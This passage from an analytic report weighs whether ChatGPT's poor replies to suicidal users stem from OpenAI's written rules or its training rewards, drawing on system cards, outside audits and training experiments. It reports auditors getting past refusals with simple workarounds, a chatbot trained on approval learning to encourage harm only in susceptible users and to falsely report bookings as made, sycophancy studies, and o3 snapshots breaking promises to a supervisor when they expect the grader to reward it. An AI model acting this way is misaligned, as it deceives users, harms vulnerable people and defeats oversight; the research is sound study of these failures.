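OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards, because its policies, graders and test conversations change. The August card also uses the lowest reasoning settings, so the two scores for Sol are not directly comparable. But models within the same card face the same kind of test, and newer models sometimes do worse. The share of unsafe replies in the dynamic test rose from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5.

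OpenAI gives no cause for that rise. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores for psychosis and mania recovered from 82.0% to 99.1% but the self-harm score did not recover, so the rise was not part of a uniform decline in mental-health performance. The June update is just as hard to explain from the card. The share of unsafe replies fell from 14.8% to 3.3%, although OpenAI kept the name GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's record of what it changed in that update could be very informative.

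When OpenAI replaced the June version with GPT-5.6 Sol in August, the unsafe share tripled to 9.9%, which the company called a statistically significant regression. It released the model anyway, noting that online experiments had not shown an increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. The decision resembles the April 2025 launch, when OpenAI also gave more weight to a user trial than to a warning from its own testers. But this time the trial measured undesirable replies, which is much better evidence than whether users liked the replies.

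Even so, an online experiment can easily miss a real increase. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or about 500 in a million. If the old model answered 2% of these badly (an invented rate), it would give 10 bad replies. A new model with a 50% higher rate would give 15, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. OpenAI likewise reported low statistical confidence in its online self-harm results for GPT-5.1.

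GPT-5.1 also provides a small test of the two causes. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational, on 12 November 2025, 16 days after tightening its written rules on delusions, mania and emotional reliance. In OpenAI's tests, the new model scored 88.3% on mental health, down from 94.4% for the October version of GPT-5, and 94.5% on emotional reliance, down from 98.6%. Because the Model Spec had become stricter, looser rules cannot explain the decline, and something in training is the likelier cause. The evidence is weak, though, because early online measurements suggested a small improvement on mental health and the offline self-harm scores barely changed.

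The GPT-6 series began in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all of the company's safety evaluations. It also reports that Astra did significantly better in conversations where signs of suicidal intent emerge only gradually, and that it improved on self-harm tests for users under 18. OpenAI had integrated new protections for teenagers into Astra's training, so the comparison again combines a new model with new safety work. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed another test, MentalHealthBench. Comparing scores over a longer period would require running the new tests on the old models.

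### Whether any comparison changed one factor alone

None of OpenAI's published comparisons changes either the written rules or the training reward while holding the other fixed. The closest to a controlled comparison of models is a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation. For the July card, OpenAI took real user conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply from each, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. It also had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own last replies, so that any distortion from the procedure would affect both models.

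In the simulation, the new model writes one reply in a conversation that the old model shaped. This keeps the user's side constant up to that reply, which no comparison of dates in the Raine case can do. The new model gave about 40% fewer disallowed replies on mental health, down from 0.03% to 0.02%, but self-harm was not among the significant changes. Because the new model writes only one reply, the simulation would miss a model that gradually draws someone toward despair. The two models may also differ in everything OpenAI did to train them.

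OpenAI has come closer to isolating a different factor, the information the model receives about earlier messages. In 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", which carry relevant warning signs forward within a conversation and into later ones. NeuronFeed, a website that summarized the results, reports that safe responses on suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant. If OpenAI changed nothing else, missing context caused some of the failures, and a company could reduce them without changing its rules or rewards.

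## Outside tests of released chatbots

OpenAI chose the prompts, graders and standards behind its published scores. Outside researchers can choose their own, but they can study only released chatbots, either by sending messages and analyzing the replies or by collecting conversations users have already had.

### The same prompts sent to different versions

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published an early study of this kind in 2023. They put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and found that some answers had changed substantially in three months. They could not determine from the comparison what OpenAI had altered.

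In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, compared two ChatGPT models. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that CCDH sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful replies** | 52 (43%) | 63 (53%) |
| **Replies that encouraged the user to continue** | 9% | 99% |

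The first difference could be due to chance. If the two models were equally likely to give a harmful reply, about 15% of such tests would show a gap at least this large. A paired analysis, which looks only at the prompts where the two models differed, might be more conclusive, but it needs the results for each prompt. The second difference is far too large to be due to chance.

CCDH also uses its own standard for "harmful". Its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* defines the term for a separate test of GPT-5 in September 2025. CCDH counted a reply as harmful if it provided instructions, encouragement or information that could enable self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder, or if it made them seem positive or normal. In that test, the researchers posed as a 13-year-old and sometimes said a request was for a presentation. ChatGPT wrote a fictional suicide note, which CCDH counted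 as harmful. A rater applying OpenAI's spec might have been unsure whether to do so, because the self-harm section had no clause on fiction. A higher rate of harm by CCDH's definition therefore does not necessarily mean a fall in spec adherence, which audits such as SpecEval measure by grading replies against a company's published rules.

OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect improvements it had made to ChatGPT in early October. It had begun releasing a safer version of GPT-5 on 3 October, 11 days before CCDH published the study. This is a fair point about ChatGPT in mid-October, but it doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and the GPT-5 that OpenAI launched in August.

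CCDH also blamed the harmful responses on safe completions, the training method that rewards GPT-5 for being as helpful as safety allows, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). Some of the results fit this explanation. GPT-5 answered prompts that GPT-4o had refused, and it often put a warning next to the risky content, as a model might if training had given it partial credit for cautious help. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety reward, and CCDH could not test the effect of the reward alone.

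The same problem affects CCDH's accusation that OpenAI traded safety for user retention. The GPT-5 responses CCDH published from its September test end by offering more, such as another slide or a chart. A reward for return visits could produce these offers, but so could a line in the system prompt or raters who like offers of further help.

### Follow-up tests in 2026

CCDH's first ChatGPT study, in August 2025, used three invented 13-year-olds. Vilcarino (2025) reports that the study had 20 prompts for each child and that more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses were harmful. That total works out to 20 responses per prompt. In November 2026 CCDH published another test with simulated children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) gives a harmful rate of 41%, which rose to 82% when the researchers used simple techniques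 to get around refusals.

CCDH's researchers had used similar workarounds in 2025, so the rate of over 50% from that year may be more comparable to the 82% than to the 41%. ChatGPT appears to have become either safer or much more dangerous, depending on which 2026 figure is used. Sending the 2025 prompts again unchanged would have settled the question.

Researchers at the nonprofit Common Sense Media describe a closer comparison in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, prompts and classifiers (automated filters) it turns on for teenagers' accounts. The institute had tested ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch, it sent the same prompts, from a set of more than 4,000, to the same kinds of accounts. Some protections held up and others got worse, and the new mode failed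 to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals the institute considered warranted.

The institute calls the launch a natural experiment, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new settings, prompts and filters. OpenAI had also updated the section of its Model Spec on users under 18, and in August it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse on OpenAI's own self-harm tests. If that replacement happened between the institute's two rounds of testing, the new model could account for some of the decline.

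### Questions and conversations graded by clinicians

A chatbot should answer some questions about suicide directly, such as how common it is in the user's country. Ryan McBain and colleagues therefore used questions that clinical experts had graded by risk, and measured how often ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini directly answered those at each level. *Psychiatric Services* published their study on the day the Raines sued OpenAI.

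The Associated Press (2025) reports that the chatbots generally avoided the highest-risk questions but handled less extreme ones inconsistently. According to 404 Media, ChatGPT gave direct answers to high-risk questions 78% of the time. The two reports are compatible because the experts' scale has a "very high" level above "high". A chatbot that recognizes danger well should answer directly less often as the risk rises, so comparing rates across risk levels is more informative than looking at any single rate.

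In McBain's study, ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated US hotline number when it declined to answer, PsyPost reports, instead of 988, which the United States adopted in 2022. A rule about giving crisis resources would not specify the wrong number, and raters have no obvious reason to prefer it. The model more likely learned the number from old text or old example replies, in which case neither a rule change nor a reward change caused the error.

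Newer tests try to capture the course of a conversation, which single questions leave out. *DistressBench* (2026), from the data company Scale AI, contains 718 simulated exchanges about suicide and self-harm, each with a scoring guide that clinicians wrote. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognized the user's distress but failed to refer the user to help in 35% of conversations.

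Such an omission does not always break OpenAI's rules, since their February 2025 text encouraged support only "when appropriate". The test is also of limited use for judging long conversations, because 416 of its 419 multi-turn tasks contain exactly three user messages. The models' ranking was sensitive to the length of their replies, so an update that only made a chatbot wordier could change its score.

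The largest of these tests is by Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* gives the number of model versions as 77. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymized patterns from them, and Transluce used these to make the simulated users more realistic. The newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been obvious, and they increasingly combined such help with advice to seek support. OpenAI said the results showed "encouraging progress".

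Transluce and CCDH mostly measured different failures, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. A model can become less likely to endorse suicide but still supply harmful material when a user requests it. Both groups also found warnings alongside harmful content.

Transluce's comparison of several companies' models provides some evidence about causes. If models from different companies stopped encouraging suicide over the same period, a revision of OpenAI's Model Spec cannot fully explain the change. The companies may have responded separately to lawsuits and public pressure, adopted similar training methods, or built models that understand distress better.

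Smaller tests can miss rare failures. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes SIM-VAIL, an automated audit that ran 810 conversations of up to 10 turns, 90 with each of nine chatbots. A chatbot that fails seriously in 1% of such conversations has about a 40% chance of showing no serious failure in 90. Short tests also miss failures that come later. In Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), a psychologist at Mpathic, a company that ran its own benchmark, says the quality of chatbots' advice tends to decline in extended conversations.

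### Logs of real conversations

Simulated users may not behave like people in a crisis. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 real messages from 19 people, in 4,761 conversations. All 19 had shown signs of delusional thinking, and one died by suicide. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

The researchers wrote 28 codes for behavior by the user or the chatbot, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. A language model read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted. Because suicidal messages were sensitive, two researchers checked all 81 that the model flagged and confirmed 69.

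| Chatbot's response to suicidal or self-harm thoughts | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's painful feelings | 66.2% |
| Discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help | 56.4% |
| Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% |

These categories can overlap because the researchers counted a response if it appeared anywhere in the next few messages. A rate of 9.9% is about seven of the 69 cases. Even if the cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. They are not independent, since one person may have written many of the 69 messages.

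The study's recruitment further limits its conclusions. Some participants answered a survey that asked for volunteers and for accounts of harm from chatbots. The researchers advertised it on social media and in public announcements, and it spread by word of mouth. Other participants came through the Human Line Project, a support organization for people whom AI has harmed emotionally, and journalists referred some whose stories they had investigated. Moore and colleagues then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, were not in English, or were unreadable.

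The 9.9% figure does not estimate how often ChatGPT encourages self-harm among its users in general, because a suicidal user who got good advice and felt better had little reason to join the study. The study shows that such replies occurred in real conversations, which no simulation can establish. It cannot show whether an update made them more common, because the researchers could not tell which model had replied to nine of the participants and had too little data from GPT-5 to compare it with GPT-4o.

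In the logs, after a message expressing romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. If romantic replies keep people talking, a company that rewarded conversation length would also be rewarding romantic replies. But the study found only a correlation, and users who are already attached to a chatbot may both prompt romantic replies and stay longer.

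### Inferring a response policy from transcripts

Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from behavior to a reward that would explain it. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) applied this method to about 47,000 turns of conversation with three chatbots. Two were Character.AI and Replika, companion services that offer users an artificial friend or character, and the third was OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

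Users donated the companion transcripts, and the researchers kept 98 from Character.AI and 47 from Replika. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study in which 110 people talked to the model every week for four weeks. The model had a minimal system prompt and remembered earlier sessions.

The method has four steps:

1. A language model puts each user message into one of five states: distress about outside events, internal distress, seeking help, expressing a belief, or none of these. It also puts each reply into one of seven types, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement.
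2. The researchers count how often each type of reply, given in each state, leads to each possible next state. A follow-up question, for example, might lead a distressed user to disclose more distress or to ask for help.
3. An algorithm searches for a reward for every combination of state and reply type. It looks for rewards under which a chatbot that favors high-value replies, with some randomness, would behave as the real one did.
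4. Those rewards give a policy, which is the probability of each type of reply in each state.

In symbols, the probability of reply type *a* in state *s* is

π(*a* | *s*) = exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) / Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*′)

where *Q* is the value of a reply, counting both its own reward and the rewards expected later in the conversation, and the sum runs over all seven reply types. As with a reward model's scores, a one-point lead means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

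GPT-4.1 tended to give advice to users in distress, while Replika asked questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because the transcripts mixed many user-created characters. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 became less likely to ask a follow-up question when users expressed internal distress, with the probability falling by about 8 percentage points a week. It became more likely to set a boundary, push back or refer those users elsewhere, by about 4 points a week, though very little of that rise was pushback.

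Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement. It may not be a decline in safety, because more frequent referral to outside help was among the things the clinicians in the Raine complaint wanted. If the study used the same version of GPT-4.1 throughout, neither new rules nor a new training reward can have caused the change. The mix of distress, help-seeking and other messages also stayed about the same from week to week. The remembered sessions are a plausible cause, which means a chatbot's replies to one person can change over a month while the model stays fixed.

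The results are less precise than the equation makes them look. A language model assigned the labels, and it agreed only moderately to substantially with human annotators. It missed most of the replies that set boundaries, pushed back or referred users to help. Counting the replies in each state predicted new conversations almost as well overall as the inferred policy did, though the policy did better in rare, safety-critical states. Each state describes only the user's latest message, so earlier disclosures have no effect on it.

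### Why an inferred reward is not the training reward

A company's chatbot may behave as if it valued giving advice over asking questions, even if its training reward did not favor advice. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover a company's training objective. The method describes the combined effect of the model, the system prompt and any safety filters.

The earlier weighted-sum example shows why. Reply A, which agrees with the user's despair, scores 0.4 higher on preference, and reply B, which expresses concern, scores 0.7 higher on rules. Suppose the preference weight is 1, the rule weight is 2, and the chatbot chooses between the replies according to their total reward, as in the equation. B's total reward is 2 × 0.7 − 1 × 0.4 = 1 point higher, so the chatbot gives reply B about 73% of the time.

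After an update, researchers find that B's share has fallen to 50%, which implies a lead of zero. The company could have caused this by raising the preference weight to 3.5, since 2 × 0.7 − 3.5 × 0.4 = 0. It could also have kept the weights and loosened its rules so that B's lead on them shrank to 0.2, since 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 = 0. The transcripts and the inferred reward would be the same in both cases. With more transcripts, researchers could measure B's share more precisely, but they still could not tell which change caused the drop.

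A company could also keep its rules and rewards but get different replies by starting from a different version of the model, because training like InstructGPT's penalizes drift from an earlier version.

### How to design a stronger outside test

Testers should name the exact version of the model they tested. OpenAI gave different scores to the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, so a result for "GPT-5" could refer to either. Dated snapshots are usually available only through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the model, but most users talk to the app, which adds its own system prompt, filters and account features.

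Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, made the same multi-turn attempts to obtain harmful content through ChatGPT's API and its app. The API produced harmful content in 62% of attempts, compared with 38% for the app. But the API served GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly served a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, and sometimes the more powerful GPT-5.5. The app's added protections or the different models could explain the gap, and Steel and colleagues could not separate the two. Testing both the API and the app is still worthwhile if researchers record which model replied.

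Hidden system prompts are harder to control. Through the API, researchers can give both versions the same prompt, which rules it out as the cause of any difference. In the app, they can't see the system prompt, and the company may change it overnight, as OpenAI did during the April 2025 episode. Researchers should at least test both versions on the same days, alternating between them.

Account history can also affect test results. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers received no parental alerts when they discussed suicidal thoughts on more than a dozen new accounts, but did receive them on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Testing only new accounts would have missed the alerts, while the older accounts alone would have made them seem more reliable than they were.

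Graders should not know which version wrote a reply, because someone who expects the new model to be worse may judge its replies more harshly. Removing the model's name may not be enough, because graders can soon guess the version if nearly every GPT-5 reply ends by inviting the user to continue and few GPT-4o replies do. The researchers could have one group grade harm after removing these closing invitations, and another group grade the invitations separately.

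Chance also limits what a test can detect. Like the timing study described earlier, a test that has to tell a 5% failure rate from 8% needs about 1,060 replies from each version:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,060

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the required number. CCDH had 120 replies per model, but by this formula it would have needed about 460 independent replies per model to reliably detect a gap like the one it found between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

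The formula assumes that replies are independent. Sending 53 prompts 20 times each gives 1,060 replies, but replies to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. If their correlation is 0.3 (an invented figure), they provide only as much evidence about how the chatbot answers suicidal users in general as 1,060 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 158, independent replies would. Repetition is still the right way to find out whether replies to those 53 prompts have changed. To generalize further, researchers need more prompts, preferably based on what real users write.

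Outsiders can also take a fixed snapshot of the model and change the system prompt, the length of the conversation or the stored memories to see whether the failure rate changes. They cannot change the rules that OpenAI's raters applied or the weights in its training reward, because both shaped the model before its release. A careful test with enough replies could therefore show that ChatGPT had become worse at answering suicidal users, but seldom whether the rules or the rewards were responsible.

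## Experiments that change the training reward and leave the rules alone

Researchers who train their own models can take one model, train it with a different reward, leave the written instructions alone and see whether the replies change. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with ChatGPT. These experiments fill the cell for old rules and a new reward in the earlier table. But most of the models are small, and few of the experiments measure replies to suicidal users.

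### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on its users' approval and reported the results in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, five months before OpenAI released its faulty GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot replied to simulated users, a second language model rated the replies as those users might, and an algorithm made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped improving, then compared the trained model with the original.

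In the therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, steal or commit violence, and they approved of replies that supported them. The original model behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging users to go ahead and advising them how. In another setting, a booking tool failed and the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded.

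The training favored harmful encouragement because the simulated users preferred it. Safety training did surprisingly little to prevent this, even though the algorithm could reinforce only replies that the model produced, and a safety-trained model seldom encourages drug use. The researchers suspect that the algorithm was good at picking out small changes in harmless replies that earned more approval.

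In one later version with more realistic users, only 2% of them approved of harmful encouragement, and the other 98% preferred sound advice. The background text typically described the first group as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the second as independent. The chatbot learned to tell the groups apart, encouraging harmful behavior in the susceptible users and giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the text did not call anyone gullible.

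An example with invented figures shows why training for approval favors encouraging only susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible. Encouragement wins approval from 90% of them and 10% of the others, while careful advice wins approval from 30% and 80%, respectively. Giving everyone careful advice earns 79.0% approval overall, and encouraging everyone earns 11.6%. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest careful advice earns 80.2%, which is 1.2 percentage points more than careful advice for everyone. Training for approval will favor even a gain this small.

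Ordinary tests can miss such a model. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Even when every user was susceptible, the scores often barely changed. A tester who opens a new ChatGPT account and sends a few prompts shows few signs of dependence, whereas Adam Raine had confided in ChatGPT for months. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o learned to treat dependent users differently, but detecting this would require a test that includes such users.

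The researchers also tried to restrain the chatbot while keeping the approval reward. They mixed in general safety data, up to 75% of the training data, but this had little effect on the harmful replies. The rule score in the earlier weighted sum protects users because it applies to the same reply as the preference score, but safety examples about other requests add no penalty to a reply that encourages a drug user.

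A second method came closer to a rule score. Another language model read each conversation and removed it from training if the chatbot's behavior was harmful. In one version, the model applied a written list of principles. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case. In the therapy conversations, the filter caught most of the plainly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. A written rule applied during training can therefore still fail, because the reward reinforces harmful behavior that the filter misses.

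### Selecting replies that keep people talking

Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to artificial friends and characters, tested engagement signals on real users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which they had further trained on novels and other literature. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, a reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score. They did not retrain the chatbot with the reward.

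Chai randomly assigned users to the same chatbot with or without the reward model, which isolates the reward unusually well. The longest trial compared three reward models with no reward model over 30 days. The table gives the change relative to no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
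| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back. So time spent and return visits are different targets, as OpenAI says when it defends its own measure.

Irvine and colleagues do not report whether the selected replies were less safe, but in their most successful trials the reward model lengthened conversations by up to 70%. The model in the earlier example breaks the self-harm ban in 1% of its replies, so lengthening a conversation from 50 replies to 85 would raise its chance of at least one breach from 39% to 57%.

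In March 2023, Vice reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after talking with a chatbot on Chai's app, and his widow blamed the chatbot. Williams and colleagues write that the replies in Vice's screenshots resemble those of their own trained models and "could have resulted" from Chai's engagement training.

That is a conjecture, because neither paper establishes whether the man's chatbot used the engagement reward, and Chai's trials gave some users a version without it. The chatbot might also have encouraged a suicidal user without the reward, since Irvine and colleagues describe training it on literature but mention no safety training. If Chai still has the man's messages and both versions, it could test whether the reward mattered by giving the messages to each version and comparing the replies.

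### Reversing which reply counts as better

Researchers can also change preference data by switching which reply in a pair counts as better. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used OLMo 3, a model whose developers published its training data and a snapshot from each stage of training.

The researchers asked each snapshot 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after training on example replies and 32% of the time after preference training. For the preference training, the developers had used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

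In about half of these pairs, a large model had written the preferred reply and a small model the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give up a correct answer under pressure. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on such pairs alone, it gave up correct answers under pressure 35% of the time. When they reversed the labels, so that the small model's replies were preferred, the rate was 0.6%. Both versions started from the same snapshot and differed only in the labels, which is about as close as an experiment can come to changing the preference signal alone.

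The difference between the two writers mattered more than the preferred replies themselves. Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model with different pairs of writers and predicted each version's sycophancy from

ln(*s*₁ / *s*₂)

where *s*₁ is how often the preferred writer gives up a correct answer and *s*₂ is how often the rejected writer does. The value is zero if both give way equally often. For the original pair it is ln 22.5, or about 3.1, and reversing the labels changes it to −3.1. This one number accounted for 76% of the variation among the 15 models. As a further control, the researchers trained OLMo 3 to imitate the preferred replies without comparing them to rejected ones, which produced less than half of the increase that DPO did.

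Reading the training data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the examples had more than one exchange. The user corrected a fact in 11 examples, and none of those showed the model wrongly backing down. A rater who checked every pair against a rule such as "don't be sycophantic" would have found nothing to correct. A company can therefore apply its written rule to each training example and still train a model that breaks the rule.

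In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found side effects well beyond sycophancy. They built thousands of ordinary-looking sets of example replies that gave models unexpected behavior outside the subject of the examples. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of the sets identified the effect only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recommending self-harm was one of the eight behaviors the team looked for. The work means that a bad reply about self-harm need not come from training data about self-harm. It does not show how often such data arises by accident, because the team searched for it on purpose.

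### Whether sycophancy comes from preference training at all

If preference training caused most sycophancy, sycophancy should appear or rise sharply at that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this with three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. They ran three sycophancy tests on snapshots from each main stage of training. One test counts how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a premise it should question when it replies to requests for personal advice and similar messages.

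| Model | After pretraining | After example replies | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The large rise in sycophancy came when the developers trained the models to imitate example replies. Across the three models and three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of example replies may be more to blame than people's preferences.

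The test counts emotional validation as sycophantic, but under OpenAI's February 2025 spec, the model was supposed to acknowledge a distressed user's feelings. A high score is therefore not always a failure in a conversation about suicide. Accepting the premise that a user is a burden to others would be much more dangerous than validating the user's feelings.

Yang's team and Blank's team both tested how OLMo 3 responds when a user disputes a correct answer, and their results seem to disagree. Preference training raised the rate at which the model gave way from 60.5% to 63.8% in Yang's test and from 12% to 32% in Blank's. The difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Yang's team put the model under increasing pressure, up to rebuttals with citations, so it already gave way most of the time before preference training. Blank's team used a single challenge, which left more room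 for a rise.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer another reason why such studies conflict. Counting changed answers doesn't separate how much a user's claim influences a model from how strongly the model favored its answer beforehand. The answer changes only if the claim's effect is larger than that initial lead. Suppose a model favors the right answer by 2 points of log odds, or about 7 to 1. A claim that takes away 1.5 points leaves the answer unchanged. If later training cuts the initial lead to 1 point, the same claim changes the answer, even though its influence hasn't grown.

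Yao and colleagues measured two behaviors separately in 13 snapshots from five families of models: agreeing with a claim in the question, and backing down when a user objects. Every model with only pretraining gave weight to a claim in the question, and more weight if the claim came from a professor, but these models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected. All the models with later training backed down more often, including those trained only on example replies. The two behaviors therefore seem to have different origins.

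For ChatGPT, where sycophancy first came from matters less than what caused it to increase suddenly. If two versions of GPT-4o share the same pretraining, the pretraining cannot explain why one flatters users more than the other. But if a company changes its example replies at the same time as its reward, the new replies are a confounder that is neither a written rule nor a preference score.

### Training a model to sound warmer

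In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) set out to change only the example replies used in training. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, including an August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. This was imitation training, so it did not change a reward, but it changed the models' style without changing any written policy.

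The original and warm models answered questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user stated a false belief and expressed an emotion.

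Any further training can damage a model, so as a control the researchers rewrote the same replies in a cold, blunt style and trained three of the models on them. The cold models made about as many errors as the original models or fewer, with changes ranging from 3 points worse to 13 points better. This is good evidence that something about the warm style caused the errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

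The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. If the same holds for conversations about suicide, warmth would make a chatbot more likely to endorse a user's despair but not more likely to supply dangerous information. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure crisis replies in their main tests, but they found early signs that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

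They also gave three of the original models a system prompt with the same instructions to be warm. Accuracy often fell, but less than after training and less consistently. This is a rare comparison of a written instruction with a training change aimed at the same behavior. However, a spec's instruction to be supportive could have a larger effect than a system prompt if raters enforced it during training.

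### Whether the reward outweighs stated intentions

When a company's reward matches its stated wishes, a model that cares only about the reward behaves just like one that follows those wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, presents a way to tell the two apart.

They worked with snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to make it more capable and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each snapshot on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents saying that OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership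 wants, and never showed a model acting on either.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, in a task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 16 points early in the run and by 78 points late in it. Both snapshots were given the same documents and test, so the 62-point increase came from differences between the snapshots, most obviously the additional reinforcement learning. In a related test of coding style, the model's responses to conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed little over the run, while the grader gained influence relative to all of them.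 This is evidence against the possibility that the later snapshot simply absorbed documents better.

If ChatGPT behaved this way in conversation, a rule against encouraging self-harm would protect users only to the extent that the model predicted graders would enforce it. The model could break a rule it had learned. In one transcript, a late snapshot's reasoning included the leadership's view that any broken commitment is a failure, then covered how its answers are usually graded, and ended with a decision to break its promise. Loosening the rule could still make such a model worse, because if graders applied the looser text, the model would predict reward for different answers.

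The evidence for that conclusion about ChatGPT is thin. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run and tested the model mainly on short programming tasks. They acknowledge that a model may take graders into account when it writes code but rely on other habits in ordinary chat. They did not test the Model Spec as an authority, and they say it might influence the model more than the grader does. Adam used GPT-4o, which was not part of the o3 run.

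### How far the results carry over to ChatGPT

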